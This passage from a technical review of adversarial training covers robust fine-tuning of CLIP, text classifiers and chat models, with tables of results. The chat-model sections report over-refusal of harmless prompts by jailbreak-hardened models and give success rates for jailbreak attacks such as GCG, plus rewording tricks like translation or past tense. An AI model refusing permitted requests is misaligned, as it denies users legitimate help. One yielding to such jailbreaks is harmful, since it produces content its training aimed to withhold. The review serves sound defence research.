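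Web captions can describe anything, so fine-tuning on them covers far more of CLIP's original range than fine-tuning on a thousand class names. A small experiment without any attack supports this. Fine-tuning on 100,000 image-caption pairs from the web left average accuracy on the 14 datasets practically unchanged at 62.14%, while fine-tuning on 100,000 ImageNet images lowered it to 60.46%.

Web images often have inaccurate captions, and Xing and colleagues argue that attacking the match between image and caption can push the image vectors far from where they belong. Training on these distorted vectors could then damage the encoder. They found that attacks on the original CLIP turned image vectors by about 34 degrees on average, compared with about 7 after fine-tuning with AdvFLYP. But they measured this on ImageNet photographs, so it doesn't show that attacks distort the vectors of web images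 more.

To limit the damage, they add a feature-level penalty, which for each perturbed image x′ is

$$\|f_\theta(x') - f_0(x')\| + \|f_\theta(x') - f_\theta(x)\|$$

with all vectors scaled to length 1. They also use a logit-level penalty, which makes the same two comparisons as PMG-AFT but with the probabilities of matching the image to each caption in the batch. The next table shows the effect of each penalty when added to TeCoA and to AdvFLYP. TeCoA with the logit-level penalty is PMG-AFT.

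| Penalty | TeCoA, clean (%) | TeCoA, AutoAttack (%) | AdvFLYP, clean (%) | AdvFLYP, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.35 | 32.17 | 54.27 | 34.94 |
| Logit-level | 54.25 | 33.89 | 53.86 | 37.40 |
| Feature-level | 52.31 | 32.94 | 57.50 | 35.01 |
| Both | 54.22 | 33.88 | 55.84 | 37.74 |

Without penalties, AdvFLYP lowers CLIP's clean accuracy by 7.8 points. The feature-level penalty recovers 3.2 of them and leaves robustness almost unchanged. The logit-level penalty adds 2.5 points of robustness and lowers clean accuracy by 0.4 points. With both penalties, clean accuracy is 1.7 points lower than with the feature-level penalty alone, so the combination is also a compromise between accuracy and robustness.

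The difference may arise because an image vector can move without raising the logit-level penalty, as long as its similarities to the captions in the batch stay the same, while any movement raises the feature-level penalty. That doesn't explain why the feature-level penalty helps TeCoA so little. Xing and colleagues think it helps less because attacks based on class labels distort the vectors less to begin with.

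Web images may also not explain much of AdvFLYP's advantage. Using the contrastive loss on ImageNet with class names as captions gave 51.66% clean accuracy and 31.23% under AutoAttack, about the same as TeCoA, so the loss alone doesn't help. Fine-tuning with both penalties on ImageNet photographs, each with a detailed caption written by a language model, reached 36.93% under AutoAttack, 3.0 points above PMG-AFT. Web images added only another 0.8 points. Detailed captions and the feature-level penalty may therefore matter more for robustness than the source of the images. On ImageNet, AdvFLYP with both penalties had a clean accuracy of 52.43%, 7.3 points below the original CLIP.

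### What the image encoder loses

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025), an earlier study with the same first author, measured how strongly the encoders respond to small differences between images. Xing et al. added weak random noise $n$ to clean images and computed the relative change in the features, $\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|/\|f(x)\|$. Adversarial fine-tuning reduced this change by orders of magnitude, though FARE kept more of the original sensitivity than TeCoA or PMG-AFT. Xing et al. conclude that the fine-tuned encoders are less expressive, and advise against relying on adversarial fine-tuning alone to protect large pretrained models.

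However, low sensitivity to noise is weak evidence that an encoder is less expressive, because random noise carries no information about what a picture shows, and robustness partly means ignoring it. Showing a loss of useful detail would require testing whether the encoder still captures meaningful differences, such as those between similar car models.

Accuracy on individual datasets is weak evidence that the encoder is forgetting subjects the fine-tuning data don't cover, rather than losing its ability to pick up fine detail. In the ImageNet experiments from 2026, TeCoA lost 28 points on Food-101 and 18 on Stanford Cars but only 5 on Oxford Pets. Telling breeds of cat and dog apart also takes fine detail, but ImageNet contains more than a hundred dog breeds and few dishes.

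The 2025 study also fine-tuned CLIP on Tiny-ImageNet, which has only 200 classes, and the losses were larger. Average clean accuracy on 16 other datasets fell from 61.51% to 40.25% with TeCoA and to 51.02% with FARE. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images lowered it to 55.80%, so about a quarter of TeCoA's loss comes from training on a narrow dataset and the rest from the attacks. On Tiny-ImageNet itself, TeCoA raised clean accuracy from 57.64% to 70.86%. (FARE raised it to 73.63%, which is hard to explain for a method that uses no labels.)

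Unlike the ImageNet networks, CLIP has fixed text vectors and much more general knowledge to lose. A ResNet that has learned only a thousand classes loses little when adversarial training changes its features, and it gets a new classifier for each task anyway. CLIP starts with knowledge from 400 million image-text pairs, and the fine-tuning data cover only part of it. As with other robust networks, fitting a new linear classifier to CLIP's frozen features would show how much usable information they still hold, since that classifier doesn't need the image vectors to line up with the text vectors.

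### Hardening the text encoder

An attacker can also alter the text, since swapping a character or two can move a sentence's vector far enough to change which image it matches. LEAF, a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, applies FARE's idea to the text encoder. It trains the encoder to give a sentence with one altered character the vector that the original CLIP gave the unaltered sentence. To find a damaging change quickly, LEAF tries a space in each of 50 random positions, keeps the position where the space moves the vector most, and then tries 50 random characters there.

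Changing one character can change the meaning of a sentence, as when "cat" becomes "car". Training a text encoder to treat the two alike demands too much invariance and lowers accuracy on image classification. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed every one-character change during training, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.7% to 65.5% for a model whose image encoder FARE had already hardened. When they excluded changes that create a new English word, it fell only to 72.6%.

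The original CLIP-ViT-L/14 had 76.4% accuracy on ImageNet. Hardening only its text encoder lowered this to 73.4%, but raised accuracy on news articles with one altered character from 44.7% to 60.1%. ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.2 points for the larger ViT-H/14 but by 1.5 points for the still larger ViT-g/14, so size alone doesn't determine the drop.

Unfreezing the text encoder during AdvFLYP worked less well, lowering average accuracy on the 14 datasets from 55.84% to 53.81% on clean images and from 37.74% to 33.89% under AutoAttack. AdvFLYP's feature-level penalty keeps only the image vectors close to those of the original encoder, so the text vectors could change freely, whereas LEAF keeps them close to their original values.

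Hardening causes a similar loss of accuracy when searching for images by unaltered captions. Hardening both encoders of ViT-L/14 lowered the share of these captions for which the right image came first from 49.11% to 48.71%. After an attack on two characters, the share was 40.22% for the hardened model and 30.66% for the original. Hardening ViT-g/14 lowered the share for unaltered captions more, from 60.64% to 55.98%.

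## What does adversarial training do to language models?

Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of CLIP's text encoder on unaltered inputs, but in earlier work, text classifiers fine-tuned on perturbed sentences often became more accurate on ordinary ones. Chat models are trained instead to refuse harmful requests even under attack, and as a side effect they usually also refuse harmless ones.

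### Text classifiers that became more accurate

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector called its embedding. Replacing words can change a sentence's meaning, and such changes are hard to detect automatically. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) therefore perturbed the embeddings instead of the words, even though the resulting vectors usually match no real word. They wanted to raise accuracy on ordinary text, not to defend against attacks.

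FreeLB fine-tunes a pretrained model with PGD. It computes the gradient for the weights at each step of the attack, rather than only at the final point, and updates the weights once with the average. This adds almost no computation, because PGD has to run the network at those points anyway. On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the test score of BERT-base, a common pretrained model, from 78.3 to 79.4, and that of the stronger RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. However, BERT-base's accuracy on MRPC, a paraphrase-recognition task, fell from 84.8% to 83.5%.

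*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) used a loss of the same form as TRADES, with a penalty for predictions that change when an attack perturbs the embeddings. A second penalty keeps each update close to the model's recent predictions. SMART raised BERT-base's scores on GLUE's development sets by 7.7 points on RTE, 4.4 on CoLA and 3.6 on MRPC, which all have fewer than 10,000 training examples. On the four tasks with more than 60,000 examples, the gains were 0.1 to 1.6 points.

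That pattern fits Jiang and colleagues' explanation that a large pretrained model easily overfits a small dataset and that requiring smooth predictions limits this. But these gains come from using both penalties together, and the penalty on updates is also meant to prevent overfitting. Zhu and colleagues give a related reason, citing a theorem that a learner unaffected by T kinds of transformation can have a generalisation error up to √T times smaller. Being unaffected by four kinds could therefore at best halve the error. They also found that the loss around a training sentence rose less after FreeLB than after ordinary PGD training.

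The perturbations were probably also effectively smaller than those in image defences. Jiang and colleagues allowed each embedding value to change by at most 0.00001. Training with very small perturbation budgets also raised clean accuracy for some image networks, so differences in budget may explain part of the contrast between text and images.

It is less clear that the gains require an adversary. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* mentions a concern about whether the adversarial examples are what helps. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on judging logical arguments regardless of their content, gives a small example. Its base model scored 57.53 both with FreeLB and with a consistency penalty that needs less computation, so the team did not use FreeLB on its larger model. The two configurations shared other ingredients,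 which may account for most of the performance.

### The aim changes for chat models

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep the right label when its input is perturbed. A chat model writes open-ended text, and the threat is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that the perturbation then doesn't have to preserve the prompt's meaning, because the model only has to avoid harmful output, whichever prompt triggers it.

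A model can meet that requirement by refusing everything. The adversarial part of the loss does not discourage refusing harmless requests (over-refusal), so the loss needs another term to keep the model useful, just as TRADES needs one alongside its stability penalty.

Searching for real jailbreak prompts during training is slow. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), by Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues, perturbs the embeddings of a harmful request instead, which allows PGD. In the notation of Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, slightly simplified, it solves

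$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y_h \mid e(x)+\delta^*) - \log p_\theta(y_r \mid e(x)+\delta^*)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)\big]$$

Here e(x) stands for the embeddings of a harmful request x, $y_h$ is a harmful response and $y_r$ is a refusal. The perturbation δ* makes the harmful response as likely as possible within the budget. The first term trains the model to make that response less likely, and the second trains it to make the refusal more likely. The last term trains it in the ordinary way on harmless prompts $x_u$ with good answers $y_u$, and α sets the balance.

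Suppose that under attack the model gives the harmful response a probability of 0.2 and the refusal 0.1. (Real probabilities of whole responses are far smaller.) The first two terms add up to log 0.2 − log 0.1 = 0.69. If training changes the probabilities to 0.02 and 0.5, the sum falls to −3.22. It can keep falling even when the model is already unlikely to produce the harmful response. Cutting that response's probability from 0.02 to 0.002, for example, lowers the sum by another 2.30. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore stop the terms from counting beyond a threshold. Their other method, CAPO, trains toward a fixed gap between the two responses, measured relative to the original model, so widening the gap further does not reduce the loss.

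Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, note that CAT needs its harmless data to keep the model from collapsing into refusing safe prompts. CAPO uses no such data and instead relies on keeping the model close to the original.

Hu and colleagues replace CAT's last term with a retain term, which compares the new model's predictions on harmless prompts with those of the original model $p_{\theta_0}$:

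$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\mathrm{ret}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

If the original model begins its answer with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10%, and the new model uses each half the time, the retain term is 0.37. If nothing has changed, it is zero. But the term covers only the prompts in the retain set $D_{\mathrm{ret}}$, for which Hu and colleagues use UltraChat, a general collection of conversations. That set may contain few prompts similar to harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, so the retain term may do little to keep the model's answers to those questions from changing.

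### Methods that work on internal states

Latent adversarial training (LAT), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, perturbs a model's hidden states, the activations it computes from the embeddings, and trains the model to respond safely despite the perturbation. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) lists 4,500 harmful and 150,000 harmless examples for LAT, and 500 harmful and 200,000 harmless examples for CAT.

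The circuit breakers method, by Andy Zou and colleagues, sets a training target for a model's hidden states. Hu and colleagues describe it as remapping the states associated with harmful content to states of refusal. LAT instead changes hidden states temporarily, as an attack, and trains the weights to withstand the change without specifying what the hidden states should become.

MixAT, by Csaba Dékány and colleagues, stays with the inputs but perturbs them in two ways, combining altered prompts with perturbed embeddings.

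Hu and colleagues argue that all these methods train on too few kinds of harmful request. A model may resist an elaborate attack and still comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates varied harmful requests with a diffusion language model and applies CAT to them, much as generated images enlarge the training set of a classifier. Raising the number of generated prompts per harmful behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of the strongest attack on Llama3-8B from 54% to 22%. But the extra data didn't make the model more willing to answer harmless prompts, whereas generated images had improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

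### How much more do the models refuse?

Hu and colleagues trained or downloaded defended versions of two open chat models and tested them on 100 harmful behaviours using five attacks, including GCG. The second column counts a behaviour as broken if any of the five attacks succeeds. MMLU and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. The "generated prompts only" model was trained on DAT's prompts without perturbations to their embeddings.

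| Model and training | GCG success (%) | Any attack succeeds (%) | XSTest compliance (%) | MMLU (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 39 | 100 | 66.0 | 63.8 | 53.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 88 | 46.4 | 63.7 | 52.0 |
| LAT | 9 | 94 | 44.4 | 61.9 | 48.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 94 | 67.2 | 63.6 | 53.3 |
| MixAT | 4 | 77 | 45.6 | 61.2 | 51.3 |
| Generated prompts only | 20 | 88 | 53.6 | 64.4 | 53.6 |
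| DAT | 8 | 36 | 46.4 | 63.9 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 92 | 100 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 61.9 |
| CAT | 9 | 93 | 54.4 | 78.7 | 60.7 |
| MixAT | 5 | 75 | 38.8 | 77.8 | 61.9 |
| DAT | 5 | 18 | 46.4 | 77.3 | 58.4 |

XSTest measures exaggerated caution using harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Hu and colleagues report a compliance rate, so a higher score means fewer refusals. Every score is a multiple of 1/250, which is consistent with XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. The original Llama3-8B complied with 165 of them and the CAT version with 116. CAT lowered the model's MMLU score by only 0.1 points, so by these measures it barely changed the model's knowledge but made it refuse more harmless prompts.

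With 250 prompts, chance can move a score by about three points, so the differences between CAT, LAT, MixAT and DAT on Llama3-8B may well be noise. The drop of about 20 points from the original model is far too large to be noise. Circuit breakers seem to avoid this drop, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit breakers' training data included XSTest, so we can't infer from their score how well the model would handle other harmless prompts.

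Training on generated harmful prompts alone (the row without perturbations) lowered compliance by 12.4 points, and perturbing their embeddings lowered it by another 7.2. Training the model to refuse more requests, without any continuous attack, therefore produced more than half of the extra refusals under DAT. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and nobody ran it for CAT's original data.

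In these experiments, Hu and colleagues set no limit on the size of the embedding perturbations and restricted only the number of attack steps, to 20 or 40. They also removed CAT's thresholds because the model was more robust without them. An unlimited perturbation could move a harmful request into a region of harmless ones, and training would then teach the model to refuse requests in that region. This would be the chat-model equivalent of training for too much invariance, and it might explain part of the remaining 7.2 points. Testing this explanation would require training models with different size limits.

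Most of DAT's lead in robustness comes from one attack, Inpainting, which succeeds on 88% of behaviours against CAT and 32% against DAT on Llama3-8B. Inpainting draws its prompts from the same kind of generator as DAT's training data, although the harmful behaviours come from a different list. Against the other four attacks, DAT is about as robust as CAT on Llama3-8B and somewhat more robust on Qwen2.5-14B.

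The equal XSTest scores of CAT and DAT on Llama3-8B also depend on the settings. On that model, the retain term had a weight of 0.45 in DAT and 0.25 in CAT. On Qwen2.5-14B the weight was 0.25 in both, and the DAT model's compliance rate on harmless prompts was 8 points lower than the CAT model's. Other settings differed too. When Hu and colleagues varied this weight and the number of attack steps on Llama3-8B, compliance varied with them, and DAT resisted Inpainting better than CAT or MixAT at similar levels of compliance.

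### Losses that multiple-choice tests miss

Le and colleagues report much larger losses from LAT. Their two original models are Llama 3 8B, which Hu and colleagues also used, and the older Llama 2 7B. GSM8K consists of math word problems, MT-Bench grades conversations, and the "clean" score measures responses to harmless prompts.

| Model and training | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | Clean (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
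|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 63.0 | 75.4 | 99 | 7.94 |
| Llama 3, LAT | 61.3 | 45.8 | 92 | 7.63 |
| Llama 3, CAT | 60.5 | 67.7 | 92 | 6.86 |
| Llama 2, original | 46.4 | 24.4 | 78 | 6.32 |
| Llama 2, LAT | 43.8 | 7.7 | 13 | 1.89 |
| Llama 2, CAT | 45.4 | 22.4 | 67 | 5.55 |

The two papers agree where they overlap, with LAT lowering Llama 3's MMLU score by 1.7 points in one and 1.9 in the other. LAT lowered Llama 2's score by only 2.6 points. The collapse appears in tests where the model has to write an answer. A common way to score a multiple-choice test is to compare the probabilities of the answer letters, and a model can rank those correctly even if it would have refused in conversation. Hu and colleagues tested LAT only on Llama 3, and all their measures of usefulness except XSTest were multiple-choice.

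The choice of base model accounts for the rest of the difference, but Le and colleagues don't explain why LAT affects Llama 2 so much more. The original Llama 2 scored only 78% on harmless prompts, against 99% for Llama 3, so LAT may have made an overcautious model even more cautious. Refusals probably don't explain all of the losses, though. On Llama 3, LAT lowered the GSM8K score by nearly 30 points and the score on harmless prompts by only 7, which looks more like damage to multi-step reasoning, unless the model refuses word problems unusually often.

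Le and colleagues also measured over-refusal directly, using harmless prompts from OR-Bench that were written to look harmful. The LAT version of Llama 3 refused 99.6% of them. The version trained with their own method, which applies latent perturbations to 66 statements about personality, refused 97.3%. Without a figure for the original model, it is unclear how much over-refusal either kind of training added.

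Le and colleagues' method kept most of Llama 3's usefulness, with 73.7% on GSM8K and 99% on harmless prompts, and GCG never succeeded against it. The method gave Llama 2 little protection, lowering GCG's success rate only from 40% to 34%. Le and colleagues report that the worst loss of usefulness was 0.9%, but their table shows Llama 3's MT-Bench score falling from 7.94 to 7.34, a loss of nearly 8%.

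Fu and Wang found that CAT lowered the quality of ordinary answers in all six models they trained. To measure quality, they had a larger language model compare each model's responses to everyday instructions with those of an older reference model. The win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model won, adjusted for response length.

| Model | GCG success, original (%) | GCG success, CAT (%) | Win rate, original (%) | Win rate, CAT (%) |
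|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 | 12.6 | 76.9 | 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 | 7.4 | 91.0 | 15.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 | 23.6 | 86.7 | 67.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 | 3.4 | 86.0 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 | 20.6 | 91.1 | 77.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 | 18.0 | 64.0 | 41.8 |

The losses in win rate range from 14 to 75 points and don't closely track the gains in robustness. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate fell by 40 points while GCG's success fell by 8, whereas Qwen2.5-7B's win rate fell by 14 points while GCG's success fell by 51. Refusals and poor answers both lower the win rate, so these figures measure a broader loss of usefulness than XSTest does, but not its cause.

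Zhang and colleagues found less over-refusal when they tested CAT models on 40 simple harmless queries. Their own CAT versions of Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B answered all 40, and the Llama3-8B version released by CAT's developers answered 85%. Most of CAT's over-refusal may therefore occur on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, like those in XSTest. But 40 queries is a small sample, and Hu and colleagues used a stricter version of CAT, without its thresholds, which could also explain some of the difference.

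Adversarial training can, however, make a model answer fewer simple, harmless queries. Zhang and colleagues' method, WARDEN, gives more weight to the harmful requests that the model handles worst. For two requests with losses of 1 and 3, ordinary averaging uses equal weights, while WARDEN might use 45% and 55%, or 12% and 88% in a stricter setting. On Llama3-8B, one version of WARDEN reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 6.25% to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of the harmless queries. Zhang and colleagues call this the main exception to their good results, but the same table includes a larger one. On Zephyr-7B, adding WARDEN to CAPO reduced the share of harmless queries answered from 97.5% to 47.5%, while the MMLU score fell by less than two points.

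### Why perturbing embeddings protects against text

An attacker can only type text, so it isn't obvious why a model should learn to resist it from perturbed embeddings. Fu and Wang studied this in a simplified transformer without the usual non-linear steps. Its prompt contains N solved examples of a regression problem followed by a question, and the model has to predict the answer. Training perturbs the embeddings of the examples by up to ε. The test attack changes the last M examples themselves, each by up to ρ. They prove that the error under attack is at most

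$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

where the σ's are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. A larger training budget ε increases the denominator and lowers the bound.

For instance, if the singular values are 2 and 1, the sum is 17 and the smaller value contributes 1 to the denominator. Leaving out the attack factor in brackets, the fraction is 17 with no budget and 8.5 with ε = 1. If both singular values are 1.5, the fraction is 2 even with no budget. Fu and Wang conclude that an embedding matrix should stretch all directions about equally.

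The result helps explain why CAT works, but an upper bound can fall while the actual error stays the same. The bound also depends on the singular values of the trained matrix, which may change with ε. The theory doesn't cover usefulness either. Its model has no harmless prompts to refuse, so it can't explain why compliance or win rates fall.

Fu and Wang tested the advice about embeddings by adding to CAT a penalty on the variance of the singular values. The win rate rose from 36.7% to 65.1% for Vicuna-7B and from 15.8% to 29.1% for Mistral-7B, but fell from 45.7% to 29.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The new method also reduced the weight on the adversarial terms from CAT's 0.5 to 0.1, which alone could preserve usefulness. Changing the strength of the penalty had no consistent effect on win rate or robustness. Fu and Wang suspect that the optimiser cancels such changes, but the penalty may matter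 less than the weight on the adversarial terms.

### Do shifted hidden states cause over-refusal?

LAT and circuit breakers change how a model internally represents or responds to harmful requests. A natural explanation of over-refusal is that harmless prompts with similar wording have similar hidden states, so training moves them towards refusal too. This is only an inference, because Hu, Le, Zhang and their colleagues provide refusal rates and benchmark scores, which don't show what happened to the hidden states of the prompts the models newly refuse.

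Results for circuit breakers hint that changing a model's internal states for harmful requests need not cause over-refusal by itself. Circuit breakers change those states most directly, yet compliance on XSTest did not fall. The method may have preserved the states for XSTest's harmless prompts because XSTest was in its training data. If so, the problem with CAT and LAT may be what their harmless data leave out.

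Over-refusal could also arise with little change in the hidden states of harmless prompts. The last layers might learn to produce refusals from the same states, just as a change in a classifier's final layer can move its decision boundary without changing the features. To distinguish this from a shift in the hidden states, one could run the XSTest prompts through a model before and after training and check whether the hidden states of the newly refused prompts had moved closest to those of harmful requests. One could then restore the original hidden states at one layer while keeping the trained weights above it. If the model answered again, the shift below that layer was responsible for the refusal. If it still refused, the changes in the later layers were enough to cause the refusal.

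## How far can the loss be reduced without giving up robustness?

Researchers have proposed many remedies for the loss of accuracy that adversarial training causes in image classifiers, and most of the papers report higher clean accuracy. That alone shows little, because training with a smaller perturbation budget can also raise clean accuracy. A remedy reduces the loss only if it raises clean accuracy at equal robust accuracy, with the same test budget, architecture and training data. The attack used to measure robust accuracy also has to be adapted to the remedy, because a standard attack can miss a weakness that the remedy introduces.

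Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with several budgets and attacked them all at 8/255. Their results show what ordinary adversarial training offers without any remedy:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 17.95 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 26.78 |
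| 8/255 | 84.07 | 31.29 |

Suppose a new method gives the same network 86.3% clean and 29.0% robust accuracy. That is 2.2 points more clean accuracy than the last row, but 2.3 points less robust accuracy. The result lies halfway between the last two rows, so training at about 6/255 would probably do as well, and the method has only traded robustness for clean accuracy. If it reached 88.5% clean accuracy with the same 29.0% robust accuracy, it would improve on that trade-off by about 2.2 points.

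The baseline also has to be good. The robust accuracy of 31.29% is low for a ResNet-18. The same architecture reached 46.74% with plain adversarial training in the experiments on Robust Alignment. Hou and Liu trained for 200 epochs and mention no early stopping, so robust overfitting may explain part of the difference.

### MeanSparse and the need for adapted attacks

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, modify a robust network after training. They freeze its weights, pass the training set through it once, and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel. Before every activation function they then insert the operation

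$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}}-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma\\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and search for the α that gives the most robustness while preserving clean accuracy. Their reasoning is that adversarial training weakens non-robust features without removing them, and that the remainder appears as small variations around the mean.

Suppose a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and α is 0.2. An attack that moves an activation from 2.1 to 1.9 has no effect, because the operation turns both values into 2. But an attack that moves it from 2.19 to 2.21 changes the output from 2 to 2.21, so the operation magnifies a small change that crosses the threshold.

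Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet, with almost the same clean accuracy. However, the operation has zero gradient near the mean, which Amini and colleagues give as a reason for not training with it. The zero gradient can also hinder gradient-based attacks, and RobustBench's corrected figure shows no gain on CIFAR-10.

### Mixing a standard and a robust classifier

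Networks with separate normalisation layers can be accurate or robust, but someone has to choose the right layers for each image. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, let the robust classifier's confidence make a similar choice. (This is a different team from the Bai and colleagues who surveyed adversarial training.) They run a standard and a robust classifier on every image and mix their class probabilities:

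$$p_{\text{mix}}(x) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{std}}(x) + \alpha\,p_{\text{rob}}(x), \qquad \tfrac12\le\alpha\le 1$$

Standard classifiers are often extremely confident when an attack has fooled them. MixedNUTS therefore discards their confidence, giving the predicted class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. The robust classifier then determines the output whenever its confidence margin, the difference between its two highest probabilities, exceeds (1 − α)/α.

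With α = 0.6, this threshold is 0.67. Suppose that on a clean photograph of a dog, the robust classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, while the standard one gives "dog" a probability of 1. The mixture gives "cat" 0.30 and "dog" 0.64, which corrects the robust classifier's mistake. On an attacked photograph of a cat, the standard classifier might again give "dog" a probability of 1. If the robust one gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.05, the mixture still predicts "cat", with 0.54 against 0.43 for "dog".

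The method depends on the robust classifier being more confident when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on clean images. Bai and colleagues found this pattern in all the robust models they compared. To strengthen it, they standardise the robust classifier's class scores, push low scores towards zero and raise the rest to a power. This shrinks small margins and widens large ones.

A search over 512 settings of this transformation selects the one that leaves the fewest clean mistakes above the threshold. On the CIFAR datasets, 98.5% of the correct predictions under attack must also stay above it. The resulting α is close to 1. On CIFAR-100 it is 0.986, so the standard classifier can change the robust one's prediction only when the transformed margin is below about 0.014.

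| Dataset | Robust network alone, clean (%) | Robust network alone, AutoAttack (%) | MixedNUTS, clean (%) | MixedNUTS, adapted AutoAttack (%) | Extra computation per image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.27 | 71.07 | 95.19 | 69.71 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22 | 42.67 | 83.08 | 41.80 | 39 |
| ImageNet | 78.92 | 59.56 | 81.48 | 58.50 | 101 |

Bai and colleagues adapt their attacks to the defence. Discarding the standard classifier's confidence removes its gradient, so they attack through a differentiable substitute and partly bypass the transformation. Without that bypass, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 would have appeared to be 42.97%.

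The training data are not equal, though. The standard classifiers learned from large additional datasets, and the one for CIFAR-100 has 91.38% clean accuracy by itself. Some of the 7.9-point gain therefore comes from extra data. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS gains 1.4 points of clean accuracy for each point of robustness lost. That is close to the exchange rate from lowering the TRADES weight from 5 to 2 in the experiments with generated images, although those used a smaller network. (Bunzel credits MixedNUTS with the smallest gap to the best standard CIFAR-10 model, 4.27 points, but that figure matches an earlier mixing method with 95.23% clean accuracy.)

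Bai and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They mixed a standard WideResNet-34-10 with one trained by TRADES, and tested the mixture against TRADES networks trained with several weights on the robustness term. The mixture had the better trade-off. A TRADES network as large as the two combined did no better than the smaller one, so size alone doesn't explain the result. However, Bai and colleagues didn't adjust the training schedule for the larger network, which may have held it back.

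### Averaging weights across threats

Mixing requires two networks at test time, whereas averaging their weights produces one. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, start with a network trained against one kind of attack, such as ℓ∞. They fine-tune copies of it against ℓ2 attacks, against ℓ1 attacks (which limit the sum of the absolute pixel changes) or on clean images, and combine the weights:

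$$\theta = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

If a weight is 0.20 in one network and 0.60 in another, averaging them with shares of 0.75 and 0.25 gives 0.30. Shares can also be negative. For example, 1.25 and −0.25 give 0.10. The networks start as copies of the same network, so each weight keeps roughly the same role in all of them.

On CIFAR-10, changing each network's share of the averaged weights moved the result smoothly from one kind of robustness to another. The best average resisted all three kinds of attack on 42.0% of images, compared with 47.2% for a network trained against all three together. Averaging sometimes improved robustness to a single kind of attack too. For example, combining the ℓ∞-trained weights at a share of 0.9 with the ℓ2-tuned weights at 0.1 gave a network that resisted ℓ∞ attacks better than the ℓ∞-trained network did. Croce and colleagues also averaged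 a robust ImageNet transformer with a copy fine-tuned on clean images, which let them choose a balance between clean and robust accuracy without further training.

They also tested averages of four ViT-B16s on ImageNet and seven variants of it. The five test sets below include images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, where the correct answer is the class of the shape. The ImageNet-C scores here are accuracies.

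| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | Shape against texture (%) | Mean of all 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.64 | 28.03 | 47.94 | 64.45 | 30.47 | 55.84 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 76.88 | 12.35 | 55.76 | 55.44 | 59.45 | 56.09 |
| AdvProp | 83.39 | 34.81 | 53.04 | 70.39 | 38.98 | 60.14 |
| One average for all sets | 82.49 | 34.31 | 53.84 | 66.82 | 38.52 | 59.46 |
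| Separate average for each set | 82.29 | 38.27 | 56.39 | 69.34 | 67.03 | 64.24 |

The shape-texture images allow a direct test that visual inspection of robust features could not, and the adversarially trained network classified them correctly almost twice as often as the standard one. The best averages for these images gave the clean-tuned copy a share of −0.4, which may subtract some of its reliance on texture. On corrupted images, the best shares depended on the corruption, favouring the ℓ1-tuned network for severe pixelation and the ℓ∞-trained one for severe JPEG compression.

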